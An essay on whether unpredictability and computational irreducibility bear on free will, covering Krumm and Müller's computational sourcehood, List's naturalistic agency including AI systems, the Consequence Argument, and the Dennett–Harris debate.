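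Some outcomes, such as one's eventual death, call for what Hieronymi names the fatalistic attitude, which is to accept that the outcome does not depend on one's decisions and to plan around it. The attitude is appropriate because nothing one decides will change the outcome, and certainty has little to do with it. Hieronymi describes someone with a genetic condition that has a 30 per cent chance of becoming a terminal illness whatever she does. She does not know whether she will become ill, and perhaps nobody can predict it, but she cannot sensibly deliberate about whether to become ill.

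Ignorance therefore explains only part of deliberation. The diner has something to work out because she does not yet know which dish her reasons favour. On MacKay's account of logical indeterminacy, in some cases no forecast could settle the choice for her. Ignorance does not explain why working this out should decide what she eats. That requires her judgement to depend on her reasons and her order to depend on her judgement. If the waiter told her that the kitchen had already picked one of the two dishes and would send it whatever she said, but refused to reveal which, she would have no reason to keep deliberating, even though she still would not know which dish she would get.

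## Does intractability make an agent the source of its actions?

The diner seems to be the source of her order because her own judgement settles it. Some physicists and computer scientists try to support this impression with the theory of computation. If nobody could work out her order without going through the same steps she does, perhaps the order really does come from her. Unpredictability would then be a reason to think that people are free, whereas the illusion view uses it only to explain why they feel free.

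The philosopher and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord objected to the simplest form of this inference in a chapter on Wolfram for Zenil's collection *Irreducibility and Computational Equivalence* (2013). Krumm and Müller quote him as calling Wolfram's explanation of free will "epistemologically correct" but "metaphysically wrong". The explanation may be right about how a will appears to us, but a will that appears free need not be free. Bringsjord adds that Wolfram never hints in his book that he thinks our decisions are in fact free. This is a little unfair, because Wolfram writes there, in a passage that Wolfram Science reproduces, that people who follow definite rules "can still in a meaningful way show free will".

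In a caption on Wolfram Science, Wolfram describes even a cellular automaton as seeming to show "an analog of free will". Rule 30 is at least as good a candidate. Nobody knows a quick way to find the millionth cell in its middle column, yet the automaton has no aims and no reasons for turning a cell black. If a process without aims can be as hard to predict as a person, being hard to predict cannot be what makes a person the source of an action.

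Wolfram also suggests that people hold young children, animals and the insane less responsible because their computations are less sophisticated, so what they do is less free of their surroundings and underlying rules. This is hard to reconcile with his view that humans are computationally no more sophisticated than all sorts of simple programs. If a simple program can match an adult's computational sophistication, so can a child's brain, and the difference in responsibility must come from something else.

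Control is a more plausible basis than intractability for calling an agent the source of its actions. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, holds that agents choose and control what they do in light of their own aims and reasons, and that this ability comes in degrees. Someone with a drug addiction keeps some of this ability and gains more as her health improves. Recovery may well make her easier to predict, because she starts keeping her appointments, but nobody would conclude that she is losing control of her life.

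Aaronson avoids Bringsjord's objection by using "freedom" in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* to mean only a strong kind of unpredictability. He sets aside the "will" part of free will as largely outside the scope of science.

### John the cook

The physicists Marius Krumm and Markus Müller accept that the difficulty of prediction explains only why agents appear free. They look for something else in the theory of computation that bears on whether agents actually are free, beginning with a story about John Smith, an emotional cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts. On some mornings he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. On others he thinks of his travels in Vietnam and makes pho.

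Suppose that physics is deterministic and that a computer can simulate it exactly. One night, scientists scan John's flat, including his brain, and load the data into the computer. They lock the computer in a safe before it starts to run, so that nothing John does or thinks in the morning can affect the result. The computer then calculates what he will have for breakfast.

An earlier version of the paper, *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (2021), gives the story two endings. If the simulation finishes early, the scientists can predict the omelette in front of witnesses half an hour before John thinks of his wife. If it finishes late, they can invite him to the laboratory after breakfast and open the safe in front of him. Either way, they may be tempted to tell him that his physical state the night before settled the matter and that his thoughts that morning had no effect.

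Krumm and Müller think the answer to whether John is free must be the same in both endings. He would be troubled that something reproduced his decision, apparently without the thoughts that he believes produced it, and this would trouble him as much at noon as at dawn. Speed is therefore irrelevant. So are Wolfram's irreducibility and Lloyd's theorem about deadlines, which could show at most that the computer in the safe would finish late.

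On this account, it matters whether the computer also had to "think about John's late wife" in some sense to reach its answer. Krumm and Müller say John may rightly be worried if it could have predicted the omelette by completely unrelated means. Otherwise, his thoughts were indispensable to the result. They suggest identifying John with the structures in his brain that produce his decisions, rather than with the particular matter they are made of. The safe then contains a second representation of John, and John is the source of the decision there as well as in his kitchen. Müller put the idea more directly in his FQXi grant proposal, *Where agents and algorithms meet*, which suggests that predicting such an agent perfectly would be equivalent to asking the agent.

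Krumm and Müller call this property computational sourcehood. A process has it if anything that reproduces its behaviour must typically contain an almost exact copy of the steps that matter, however long the reproduction takes. Computational sourcehood is therefore a stronger condition than computational irreducibility. If a very slow computer worked out what John would have for breakfast by a wholly different method, his choice could still be irreducible, because the computer saved no time, but John would lack computational sourcehood.

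### What Krumm and Müller established

The computer in the safe is a universal machine, which means it can produce the output of any Turing machine from a description of that machine and its input. Krumm and Müller conjecture that for a large class of machines, every universal machine that reproduces their output must, on most inputs, pass through copies of their successive states. If they are right and John's brain works like a machine in this class, a universal computer would usually have to copy his thoughts to find out what he will cook.

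They first confirm that a universal machine from a 1977 textbook by Fred Hennie makes such copies. One part of its tape holds the rules of the machine it simulates, another holds a copy of that machine's tape, and a third is scratch space. Hennie writes the rules in 1s and 0s. For example, the rule "in state 0, on reading a 1, write a 0, move right and go to state 1" becomes the list 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where the fourth number stands for the move right. Each number *n* is then written as *n* + 1 ones, with a 0 between runs, which gives 101101011011.

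To simulate one step, the universal machine copies the current state and symbol into the scratch space and searches the rules for one that begins with that pair. It then changes the copied tape as the rule directs and repeats the process. After each step, someone who knew where to look could read off the complete state of the simulated machine. If the computer in the safe worked like this, it would go through a copy of every state of John's brain, including whichever ones amount to remembering his wife.

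Not every universal machine has to work like this, because some machines do useless work. For example, a machine might count the digits of its input, find the 1,048,576th (2²⁰th) prime number if there are twenty, and stop without printing anything. A universal machine could recognise this wasteful machine from its description and stop at once, reproducing the blank output without finding any primes. Adding idle states that the wasteful machine never enters gives infinitely many exceptions of the same kind. So the conjecture can hold only for machines that are neither trivial nor extremely wasteful, and Krumm and Müller have not yet defined that class.

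Defining a copy is a harder problem. The simulating machine may record the other machine's states in its own code, so the definition has to allow some translation between them. If every state had to look exactly the same in both machines, even Hennie's machine would fail the definition, since its tape also contains the rules.

If a machine counts as containing a copy of John whenever a fast program can translate its states into his, too many machines will count. For example, a machine could ignore its input and write another 1 on its tape at every step, like a clock. A fast program could go along the tape, run one step of John's simulation for each 1, and end with the correct state of John's brain at that moment. The machine would then count as containing a copy of John, even though the translating program did all the simulating.

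The same standard also seems to leave out machines that do contain a copy. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that simulates step by step, as Hennie's does, but scrambles the parts of the simulated tape it is not currently using. It flips digits according to a fixed rule that takes exponentially many steps to work out, and it erases its working after each step, so no quick program could read the copy even though it is there. Their argument is informal and depends on several assumptions they have not proved.

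The proposed solution is to require that the translation preserve structure, whether or not it is easy to carry out. If two states of the simulated machine are close, the matching states of the simulator should be close too. In Hennie's machine, changing one symbol on the simulated tape changes only a few digits. The clock fails because two simulated states that differ in one digit can correspond to clock states that are very far apart. The scrambling machine should pass, since flipping a digit of the original flips only one digit of the scrambled version.

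| | Hennie's machine | The clock | The scrambling machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it really simulate step by step? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can a fast program recover the simulated states? | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |
| Do close simulated states match close states of the machine? | Yes | No | Apparently |

Nobody has yet turned this into a definition. Krumm and Müller doubt that counting the digits in which two states differ is the best measure of closeness, and they think a better one may require more abstract mathematics. Until someone finds the right measure, their conjecture is promising but too imprecise to prove or refute.

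### What a copy in the safe would show

Even if someone settled the definition and proved the conjecture, the result would not distinguish John from systems that nobody regards as agents. The conjecture is about Turing machines in general, so a program that simulates the weather could have computational sourcehood as easily as John. Krumm and Müller accept this limit and choose to leave aside deliberation, praise and blame so that they can study sourcehood alone.

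The conjecture also seems unnecessary for answering the scientists. They infer that John's thoughts in the morning had no effect, because his state the night before had already determined that he would have the omelette. This is the fatalist's mistake again. Whatever happened in the safe, John's state the night before led to the omelette by leading him to remember his wife.

It is also unclear whether John should worry if the computer did find a shortcut. A shortcut for predicting a process leaves the process unchanged. The shortcut for rule 150 gives the colour of a distant cell without running the automaton, but when the automaton runs, that cell still gets its colour from the three cells above it. Similarly, a neighbour who sees John buying cranberries might predict the omelette without knowing that he was ever married, but John would still make it because of his grief.

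Krumm and Müller could reply that the neighbour guesses only one breakfast, whereas the computer in the safe would have to reproduce everything John does. If it did this with nothing in it corresponding to grief, that would be very surprising, and it might make us doubt that grief was guiding him. But then the computer would only be indirect evidence about what goes on in John's head, and examining John would give better evidence.

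Incompatibilists will instead object that computational sourcehood would show only that the causes of the omelette have to pass through John, not that they begin with him. Many of them take being the source of an action to mean that its causes begin with the agent. The copy in the safe starts from a scan of John's brain, and both owe their memories to a past that neither of them chose.

### From agency to undecidability, and back

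Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, tries to prove a link between agency and unpredictability. Azadi calls an agent autonomous if its immediate surroundings do not completely fix its internal states, it generates some of its actions from its own internal logic, and it can both read from and write to its environment. Azadi argues that an autonomous agent that can pursue arbitrary goals can work as a universal Turing machine, using its internal states as the machine's states and its environment as the tape. Such an agent could run any program, so a method that always correctly predicted whether it would ever reach the state that means "finished" would solve the halting problem, which no method can do.

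The weak point is the step from autonomy to universal computation. Azadi's proof uses internal rules chosen to match those of a universal machine, so it shows only that some autonomous agents can compute anything. A heater with a thermometer and a timer tracks the hour whatever the room's temperature, switches itself on at six by its own program, and warms the room it measures. It seems to meet all three conditions, but anyone who knows its program and the weather can predict what it will do. Requiring that the agent can pursue arbitrary goals would rule out the heater, but the proof counts completing any computation as a goal, so this requirement comes close to assuming the conclusion.

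Even if the proof worked, it would not follow that undecidable systems are autonomous, which must be true if undecidability is to give a principled way to separate autonomous systems from others, as Azadi claims. The automaton Rule 110 is a counterexample. Matthew Cook proved that it can carry out any computation, so no method can answer every question about what it will eventually do. But it has no surroundings to read from or write to, so it fails Azadi's definition of autonomy.

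Azadi also denies that AI systems can have genuine agency, however complex they are. The computers that run them can carry out any computation, given enough memory, so for Azadi too something other than undecidability must separate agents from other systems. One of Azadi's further requirements, that an agent harness energy from its environment to maintain its own organisation, has nothing to do with being hard to predict.

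Nayakar and Srikanth do make the converse inference, since they identify free will with dynamics that no algorithm can compute. Clech (2026), in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, explicitly refuses to. He first sets out what he thinks a free act is, including that the agent is its source, and only then considers what might follow about computation, so the difficulty of computing an act is not part of what makes it the agent's own. That order seems right, because if we defined agency by computational difficulty, we could not ask whether a process that is hard to compute is an agent.

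### Agency as part of the best explanation

In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, the philosopher Christian List says he thinks free will requires an agent to pursue goals based on its beliefs and desires, to have more than one course of action open to it at least sometimes, and to have intentions that cause its actions. None of these conditions involves intractability. List argues that we are entitled to think people meet them because our best explanations of human behaviour describe people this way, and we could not explain their behaviour otherwise.

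For example, suppose one taxi driver takes List to Victoria Station on Monday and another takes him to King's Cross on Tuesday. A physical description of the two trips would involve different brains, muscles and cars, and it would be hard to find in it why both trips ended where List wanted. This is easy to explain if we treat the drivers as agents who each understood where he wanted to go and had a reason to take him there. A demon with unlimited computing power could have predicted both trips atom by atom, but it would have needed to see this same pattern to explain what they had in common.

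A sceptic may call this a useful fiction, since physics describes only particles and forces. List replies that physics does not describe unemployment either, yet nobody concludes that unemployment is unreal. To find out whether something exists, we consult the best theories of the relevant subject, which for choices are theories of human behaviour.

On this account, an agent can be entirely predictable. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), List mentions that he dislikes alcoholic drinks and so always orders something else in restaurants. His friends can predict this because they know his reason, and the choice is still his own. Rule 30, by contrast, is hard to predict, but supposing that it wants black cells does not help explain anything it does.

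List also explains what it means for an action to come from the agent. When he raises his hand to vote yes in a committee, some exact pattern of activity in his brain produces the movement. If that pattern had been slightly different but he had still intended to vote yes, his hand would still have gone up. If he had not intended to, it would have stayed down. So the intention makes the difference, while the exact pattern is too detailed to do so. By this standard, John's memory of his wife is a cause of the omelette if he would not have made it without remembering her, whether or not a computer could have reached the same result another way.

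### Alternatives at the level of psychology

List argues that people have real alternatives even if physics is deterministic, because whether a system is deterministic depends on the level at which we describe it. Suppose a rule multiplies a number by ten and drops the whole-number part, and we describe each number only by its first digit after the decimal point. Then 0.731648 and 0.748205 are both in state 7, but one step later the first is in state 3 and the second is in state 4. The exact number determines everything that follows, but being in state 7 does not. List thinks psychological states are like this. Many different arrangements of neurons could amount to the same beliefs and desires, and some may lead a person to choose the fish and others the risotto.

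An obvious objection is that this openness is only ignorance, because a forecaster who could read only one digit would face the same uncertainty, and more digits would remove it. List replies that a description of someone's psychology does not mention the exact arrangement of her neurons, so the objection merely repeats that physics is deterministic. He sees no reason to treat the most detailed description as the only real one. There may not even be a most detailed description, since he and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent.

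This is a good defence of psychology, but it less clearly answers the Consequence Argument. If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature allowed the diner only one order. An incompatibilist worried about that will not be reassured that the diner's beliefs and desires, described on their own, allowed two.

List also denies that this kind of openness makes her choice a matter of luck. If she orders the risotto because she endorses that choice, her intention makes the difference, even though she could have had the fish. This argument is convincing when she clearly prefers one dish. But in one of Balaguer's torn decisions, she favours neither dish, and nothing in her psychological state explains which one she picks.

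List says he would stop believing in free will, in his sense, if the best theories of human behaviour came to depict people's psychology as deterministic. Good forecasts alone would not be enough, as the example of his friends shows. The new theories would have to explain what people do without assuming that people ever had other options.

### AI systems

List applies the same test to AI systems, asking whether the best explanation of a system treats it as an agent with options and control. If a self-driving car fails to stop at a junction, for example, an engineer may learn more by finding out how the car represented the road than by following its arithmetic. In his view, it does not matter whether a system's algorithms are deterministic or its output unpredictable. Nor do its mechanical parts rule out agency, because a human body also consists of mindless cells.

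Whether a system has anything like beliefs and goals is then largely an empirical question. A language model that gives different users inconsistent answers may have no stable beliefs. But List cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode where places are and when events happened, even when the wording of the prompt changes.

He excludes thermostats and chess computers. We can describe a chess computer as choosing the best move, but he thinks we can explain its behaviour equally well with a rule that takes each position to the next one. He acknowledges that if we can state this rule only by referring to the score the program tries to maximise, we may not have got rid of its goal.

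List thinks we may treat a system as we treat people when it is so complex that explaining it without reference to goals is practically infeasible. This brings computational difficulty back into his account, but difficulty alone cannot make a system an agent. Nobody could follow all 64 rounds of SHA-256 in their head, yet treating the function as an agent would explain nothing. When a low-level explanation fails, we have reason to try another kind, but the system counts as an agent only if an explanation in terms of goals succeeds.

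List does not think free will in this sense requires consciousness or makes a system morally responsible, since responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. A system that acts only when someone gives it a task can have free will while it carries out the task, much as an animal does between periods of hibernation.

### Responding to reasons

List makes a parallel case for companies and other organised groups, citing the philosopher Kendy Hess's argument that corporations act freely because they act from their own "reasons-responsive mechanisms". Responsiveness to reasons is a compatibilist idea, and John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built a theory of moral responsibility on it in 1998. Roughly, people control an action if the process that led to it would have led them to act differently if they had had a good enough reason to. This can be true in a deterministic world, because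 it concerns what would happen if the reasons were different.

Even if the diner and the phone that runs a hash function on the menu are equally hard to predict, only the diner responds to reasons and would switch dishes on learning about the shellfish.

It also seems to add something to List's conditions. Luke is too afraid of open spaces to choose to go outside. He would go out if he intended to, so his intention makes the difference to what he does. But he cannot form that intention in response to a good reason, such as a friend's wedding. List can answer that the best explanation of Luke's behaviour would not include going out among his options. That is probably right, but a psychologist could establish it only by finding out how Luke responds when he has a reason to go.

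John does better because, although he makes the omelette out of grief and not after comparing different breakfasts, he would cook something else if he found that the eggs had gone off. An accurate simulation of him would do the same if someone changed its data so that the eggs had gone off, even if it ran a thousand times slower than John.

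## If ignorance explains the feeling, is free will an illusion?

Intractability does not make anyone the source of an action, but the illusion view could still be right about where the feeling of choice comes from. Its last step moves from the claim that ignorance produces this feeling to the conclusion that free will is an illusion. This is a debunking argument, which attacks a belief by showing that what causes people to hold it is unrelated to whether it is true.

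Suppose the thermometer on a restaurant wall has been stuck at 21 degrees for years. A customer who trusts it believes the room is at 21 degrees. When the waiter tells her the thermometer is stuck, she loses her reason for the belief, but the room may still be at 21 degrees.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols develops the argument in his book *Bound*. He thinks people naturally assume that every event has a cause, but they cannot find the causes of their own choices by introspection, and they take this as evidence that nothing determined those choices. Introspection is a poor guide to what causes a decision, so Nichols concludes that "our intuition of indeterminism counts for nothing". A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this shows only that the belief is unfounded. We might still make undetermined choices, and the argument has little force against a libertarian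 who has other grounds for thinking we do.

An illusion also involves a mistake. The lines with arrowheads look unequal but are equal. So the argument that free will is an illusion has to assume, often without its defenders saying so, that something false seems true to people when they feel free. The philosopher Russell Blackford made part of this point on his blog Metamagician3000, in a 2010 post about the writer Sam Harris. He agreed that nobody has free will in the sense he took Harris to mean, but said that whether it is an illusion depends on whether people seem to have it. Nobody has wings either, but that isn't an illusion, because nobody seems to have them.

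### What seems true to the diner

While the diner hesitates between the fish and the risotto, at least three things might seem true to her.

| What might seem true | Is it true if determinism is? | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| "I do not yet know what I will do." | Yes | She foresees her order. |
| "What I do depends on my deciding." | Yes | The kitchen will send the risotto whatever she says. |
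| "With the same past and laws, I could do otherwise." | No | The past and the laws allow only one order. |

Honma and colleagues distinguish three matching interpretations of the feeling. They call the one about knowledge "epistemic", the one about what she would do if she willed it "classical compatibilist", and the one about what she could do given the same past and laws "incompatibilist".

The debunking argument does not undermine the diner's sense that she does not know what she will order, because she has that sense as a result of not knowing. Her sense that the order depends on her deciding is less secure, since Wegner and Wheatley found that playing people a relevant word could raise their ratings of how much they had intended to stop a cursor. But that sense is usually a fair guide, and people rarely feel that they are deciding things they don't control, such as the weather. Only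 the belief that she could do otherwise with the same past and laws resembles the belief about the temperature. She would feel the same whether or not the past had left both dishes possible, so the feeling is no evidence either way. If determinism is true, the belief is false.

Whether the feeling is an illusion therefore depends on which of these it contains. Surveys of how choosing feels give mixed results, and philosophers also describe the feeling differently. Honma and colleagues quote Timothy O'Connor, who says it seems to him that he is the source of his decision "in a way not prefigured by what has gone before". They also quote Adolf Grünbaum, who gives the determinist's reply that the feeling shows only that we acted on our strongest desire and could have acted otherwise if a different motive had prevailed.

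Even if O'Connor has described the feeling correctly, the diner might feel that nothing had settled her order, be wrong about that, and still order freely. Justin Capes argues in a 2023 article (abstract on PhilArchive) that our experience as agents does not support the claim that free will requires indeterminism. Honma and colleagues give a reason to resist separating free will from the experience of it. They think that ordinary understanding has some authority over which processes deserve the name "free will", and that the experience of deliberating has probably shaped that understanding.

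### Harris, Hossenfelder and Coyne

In *Free Will* (2012), Sam Harris argues that the popular idea of free will rests on two false assumptions: that we could have behaved differently than we did, and that we are the conscious source of most of our thoughts and actions. He argues that either earlier causes determine what we will or chance produces it, and that we are not responsible in either case. He writes that our wills are "simply not of our own making" and that thoughts and intentions come from causes we are unaware of and do not control.

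Harris's argument so far resembles Spinoza's, but Harris thinks that the feeling of free will disappears when we examine it. Anyone who briefly watches her own mind may notice that thoughts just appear, and that she does not decide which will come next. This is awkward for the view that the illusion comes from ignorance, because a person watching her thoughts appear is as ignorant of their causes as she was before. If she stops feeling that she is their author, ignorance alone did not produce that feeling, and something else, perhaps inattention, must have contributed.

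On her blog Backreaction, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues against free will without mentioning ignorance. She claims that everything in the brain consists of particles that follow the laws of nature, and that all the known fundamental laws are deterministic or random. You do not have free will if the past determines your decisions, she argues, or if they are random, because nothing can influence a random decision. A mixture of the two does not help. She dismisses as "pseudo free will" the view that a choice is free if nobody else could have predicted it. She does not think free will is impossible, because laws that are neither deterministic nor random are conceivable, but she sees no evidence that nature follows any.

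Hossenfelder agrees that what people do depends on their deciding, because a brain has to work through an evaluation to reach a result. In her words, "you are what makes the decisions". Yet when a reader of her blog objected, she replied that, as far as we know, nothing can influence your future, including you. The reader answered that this was plainly false in the normal sense of "influence". Her account of decisions supports the reader, since the diner's comparison of the dishes influences what the diner eats. The diner cannot influence the past or the laws that produced the comparison.

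Stephen Wolfram told an interviewer that computational irreducibility is how humans "end up freeing ourselves from the deterministic rules". The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne replied in *Stephen Wolfram (and I) on free will* (2012), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, that behaviour can look random and still be determined, and that chaos in the brain would not give us free will either.

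His own definition of free will is the incompatibilist one, that we would have it if we could have chosen differently with every particle in the universe back in the same place. His readers pointed out that quantum chance might produce a different choice, which he did not want to count as freedom. He tried requiring the different choice to be conscious, but decided that this would not work either, because a choice produced by quantum events might still seem conscious. He concluded that, for him, whether we have free will depends on whether quantum indeterminacy affects human behaviour.

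This leaves Coyne in a weak position to call free will an illusion. By his definition, whether people have free will is as open as the dispute between Sapolsky and Mitchell over noise in the brain. If Mitchell is right, Coyne would have to say that people have free will because of events that he doesn't think make anyone free. In *More on free will from Sabine Hossenfelder* (2023), he still describes himself as a hard determinist who acts as if his decisions were free, because our brains do not let us live without feeling free.

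### The Consequence Argument in steps

Harris, Hossenfelder and Coyne all assume that a choice is not free if the past and the laws settled it. Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument is an attempt to prove it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* sets out a formal version. Let N*p* mean that *p* is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is. Let *H* describe the whole world at some time before there were any people, let *L* state all the laws of nature, and let *R* say that the diner orders the risotto. The argument uses two rules:

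- **Alpha:** if *p* is logically necessary, then N*p*.
- **Beta:** if N*p* and N(if *p* then *q*), then N*q*.

Van Inwagen illustrates Beta with the sun. If nobody has a choice about whether it explodes, and nobody has a choice about whether life on earth ends if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether life ends. The proof assumes determinism and runs as follows:

1. It is logically necessary that if *H* and *L* are true, so is *R*. This is what determinism means.
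2. So it is logically necessary that if *H*, then (if *L* then *R*).
3. So N(if *H*, then (if *L* then *R*)), by Alpha.
4. N*H*, because nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. So N(if *L* then *R*), by Beta.
6. N*L*, because nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. So N*R*, by Beta. Nobody, including the diner, has a choice about her order.

In 1996 McKay and Johnson showed that Beta is invalid. It implies that if nobody has a choice about *p*, and nobody has a choice about *q*, then nobody has a choice about *p* and *q* together. Suppose a fair coin stays in someone's pocket all day. She has no choice about the fact that it does not land heads, or about the fact that it does not land tails, since she cannot make a fair coin land on a particular side. But she has a choice about whether it lands neither heads nor tails, because she could toss it.

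Van Inwagen conceded the point and strengthened N. In his new version, N applies to a statement only if nobody can do anything that *might* make it false. This rules out the coin case, because tossing the coin might make it land heads. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* points out that stronger premises weaken the argument, and shows that only one of the two premises needs strengthening. Finch and Warfield instead kept the old N and replaced Beta with a safer rule, that nobody has a choice about what follows logically from something they have no choice about. Since *R* follows logically from *H* and *L* together, the proof needs only the premise that nobody has a choice about *H* and *L* together.

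David Lewis's objection applies to the repaired versions too. Suppose determinism is true and the diner orders the risotto, but could have ordered the fish. If she had ordered the fish, either the distant past or the laws would have been different. Lewis accepts that a law would have been broken, but he denies that her order would have broken it. The exception would have come a little earlier, perhaps in a few of her neurons. So a compatibilist has to say that she could have done something she would have done only if a law had been broken, but not that she had the incredible ability to break one. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on his *Thinking about Free Will*, van Inwagen considers Lewis's paper "the finest essay that has ever been written in defense of compatibilism".

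According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis shows that compatibilists are not committed to absurd powers, but incompatibilists are right to find even the weaker ability hard to believe, because we naturally think that we can do only what the past and the laws allow. Compatibilists have another explanation of why the past seems fixed and the future open. Our choices cause later events but never earlier ones, even if determinism is true. The dispute is over what "can" means, and the proof assumes one answer when it treats our powers over the past and the laws as settling our powers over everything that follows from them.

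No step of the proof refers to what anyone knows or could compute, so if the proof works, it also works in a world where everyone can foresee every choice. Ignorance might then explain why people do not notice that they lack free will, but not why they lack it.

### Dennett's reply to Harris

The philosopher Daniel Dennett agrees with Harris that nobody is an immaterial soul or the ultimate author of their own character. In *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"* (2017), he argues that a better concept of free will survives these discoveries. When people learned that the sun does not go around the earth, they did not conclude that there was no sun, and we do not call sunsets illusions.

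Harris accuses compatibilists of changing the subject. He says that people feel they are their conscious minds, and that telling them they are everything that goes on in their bodies is like telling them they are stardust, which is true but not how they feel. Dennett replies that he is correcting a mistake, just as Harris is. But correcting a mistake sometimes means giving up the concept. When people stopped believing in magic, they concluded that there were no witches, not that witches were women without magical powers. So the question is whether free will has to be undetermined, as witches have to have magic, or could turn out to be determined, just as the sun turned out not to go around the earth.

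Dennett's best reason for comparing free will to the sun is that the ability to do otherwise, as people test it, doesn't depend on what would happen if exactly the same past were repeated. The philosopher J. L. Austin missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it under precisely the same conditions. He thought further experiments might confirm this. But if Austin lined up ten similar putts and sank nine, the light, the grass and the golfer would differ a little each time. Those differences make the experiment informative, because an ability has to work across varying conditions. Similarly, a car travelling at 60 miles an hour can go at 80, though not with the accelerator exactly where it is.

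This is convincing about abilities in general. An incompatibilist can accept it and still ask whether Austin could have holed that particular putt, given everything that led up to it. The question matters more when we blame someone than it does in golf, because we blame him for what he did on one occasion. The fact that he usually resists such impulses may not seem enough to justify blaming him.

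Dennett has a better reply to Harris's claim that people who do not know what they will do next are not in control. A driver does not know in advance each small movement she will make on the wheel, but she knows she will steer safely, and nobody would say the car is out of control. Harris also says that he could not influence the events in his brain that made him choose coffee over tea. Dennett answers that Harris could not influence them at that moment but could have done so earlier, for instance by reminding himself to have tea. So a person can control choices whose immediate causes she cannot see.

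### A feeling that matches something real

*Computational Irreducibility and the Phenomenology of Free Will*, a December 2025 preprint, argues that the felt openness of a choice is not an illusion, even if determinism is true, because it corresponds to a real feature of the decision process. On this account, human decisions are what Wolfram calls Class 4 processes, which mix order with apparent randomness and are computationally irreducible. The preprint defends this view against four major objections, including one based on Libet's experiments. *Applying computational irreducibility to free will and consciousness*, a summary of the theory on a Wolfram forum, proposes testing it with measures of complexity in brain recordings.

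Nobody has shown that human decisions are irreducible, but the argument would have a problem even if they were. It relies on the outcome being unknown until the process has run, so if the diner feels only that she does not yet know what she will do, her feeling is accurate. But the forum summary describes the feeling as the sense that several futures are "genuinely open", and in a deterministic world only one is. A feeling can correspond to something real and still be an illusion, just as a mirage is produced by hot air bending light but looks like water. The Libet objection needs a separate answer. If the brain had settled a movement before the person decided on it, her sense that the movement depended on her deciding would be false, however hard the movement was to compute.

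Lloyd also thinks the feeling is reasonable. He quotes Samuel Johnson's remark that "all theory is against the freedom of will; all experience for it", and cites surveys in which most people regard the world as mechanistic and themselves as free. He thinks his theorems make it rational to hold both views, though he accepts that compatibilists and incompatibilists can each use the theorems to support their own positions.

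### Would a better predictor make anyone less free?

Suppose a laboratory builds a machine that can foresee everything the diner will order. She never hears of it, and her tastes, her memory and her way of weighing one dish against another stay the same. If being free meant that nobody could predict her choices, she would lose her freedom when the machine was finished and regain it whenever the machine broke down.

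Doyle can avoid this result because he defines free will as the ability to surprise Laplace's demon, whose powers never change. On his definition, the machine would show that she had never been free. But his criterion has a similar problem when people make up their minds. Suppose that on most Fridays a quantum event settles whether the diner goes out, so even the demon cannot foresee it. One week she promises to meet a friend, and she takes promises so seriously that she is now certain to go. The demon can foresee this, so by Doyle's criterion giving her word has made her less free. It seems more accurate to say she has used her freedom. Dennett counts making a promise and keeping it among the experiences that suggest we have free will.

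Most people agree that prediction alone does not threaten free will. Harris imagines a brain scanner that reveals people's decisions before they are aware of them, and expects it to expose the feeling of free will as an illusion. Nahmias and Thompson's *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* reports how 122 students reacted to a similar story. In it, a woman named Jill wears a scanner for a month, and neuroscientists use it to predict all her decisions, including her votes, with complete accuracy. They can foresee even her attempts to trick them, but only because nobody tells her the predictions. About 91 per cent of the students agreed that Jill voted for governor of her own free will, and 90 per cent that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12 per cent agreed that people would not have free will if the technology existed.

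These answers show what students at one university think free will is, not whether anyone has it. But they are a problem for Harris, who relies on the ordinary idea of free will and expects prediction to undermine it.

According to the abstract of *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (2014), most people see prediction from brain activity as a threat to free will only when it makes them worry that someone might manipulate the agent. Nahmias and Thompson also cite a study by Alfred Mele in which 79 per cent of participants said that people on a drug that makes them comply lack free will.

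A predictor can reduce someone's freedom if its owner uses it to manipulate them. If a restaurant learned that a diner never refuses dessert when she is tired, it could keep her waiting until she was tired. She would lose some control because the restaurant was trying to get round her judgement. If the past and the laws of nature determine her choice, nobody is manipulating her. Responding to the puppet strings on the cover of Harris's book, Dennett argues that nobody is controlling him when light from a ripe apple leads him to pick it.

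### Praise and blame

Harris opens his book with two burglars who murdered a mother and her two daughters in Connecticut in 2007. One of them had been repeatedly raped as a child. Harris says that if he had been that man, atom for atom, he would have done the same, so luck is the decisive difference between them. Without free will, he thinks, societies can still deter, rehabilitate or contain criminals, but a justice system centred on punishing them makes no sense. Coyne takes a similar view in *Sabine Hossenfelder says we don't have free will* (2020). He rejects moral responsibility because he thinks it requires the ability to have made the right choice. He keeps reward and punishment because our acts come from our brains.

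Hossenfelder (2022), in *Existential Physics*, replaces blame with a question about what to do next. If a friend is late because of a flat tyre, it is unlikely to happen again, and getting angry might end the friendship. If someone is dangerous, locking them up protects other people, whereas trying to change the initial conditions of the universe helps nobody. This explains many of our practices, but a man who poisons his only rich relative for the inheritance may be no danger to anyone afterwards. Hossenfelder could defend punishing him as a deterrent, but most people would also think he deserves blame, and a forecast of his future behaviour does not explain why.

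Dennett thinks that people can deserve punishment without being ultimately responsible for who they are. A footballer who commits a vicious foul gets a red card, and the referee does not ask about his upbringing. The rules are fair because they apply to players who can understand and follow them, and the game would not be worth playing without rules. Dennett thinks that in society, too, the people eligible for punishment are those who can respond rationally to reasons such as warnings and promises. He points out that Harris relies on the same distinction in recommending that we hold people responsible where this can change what they do.

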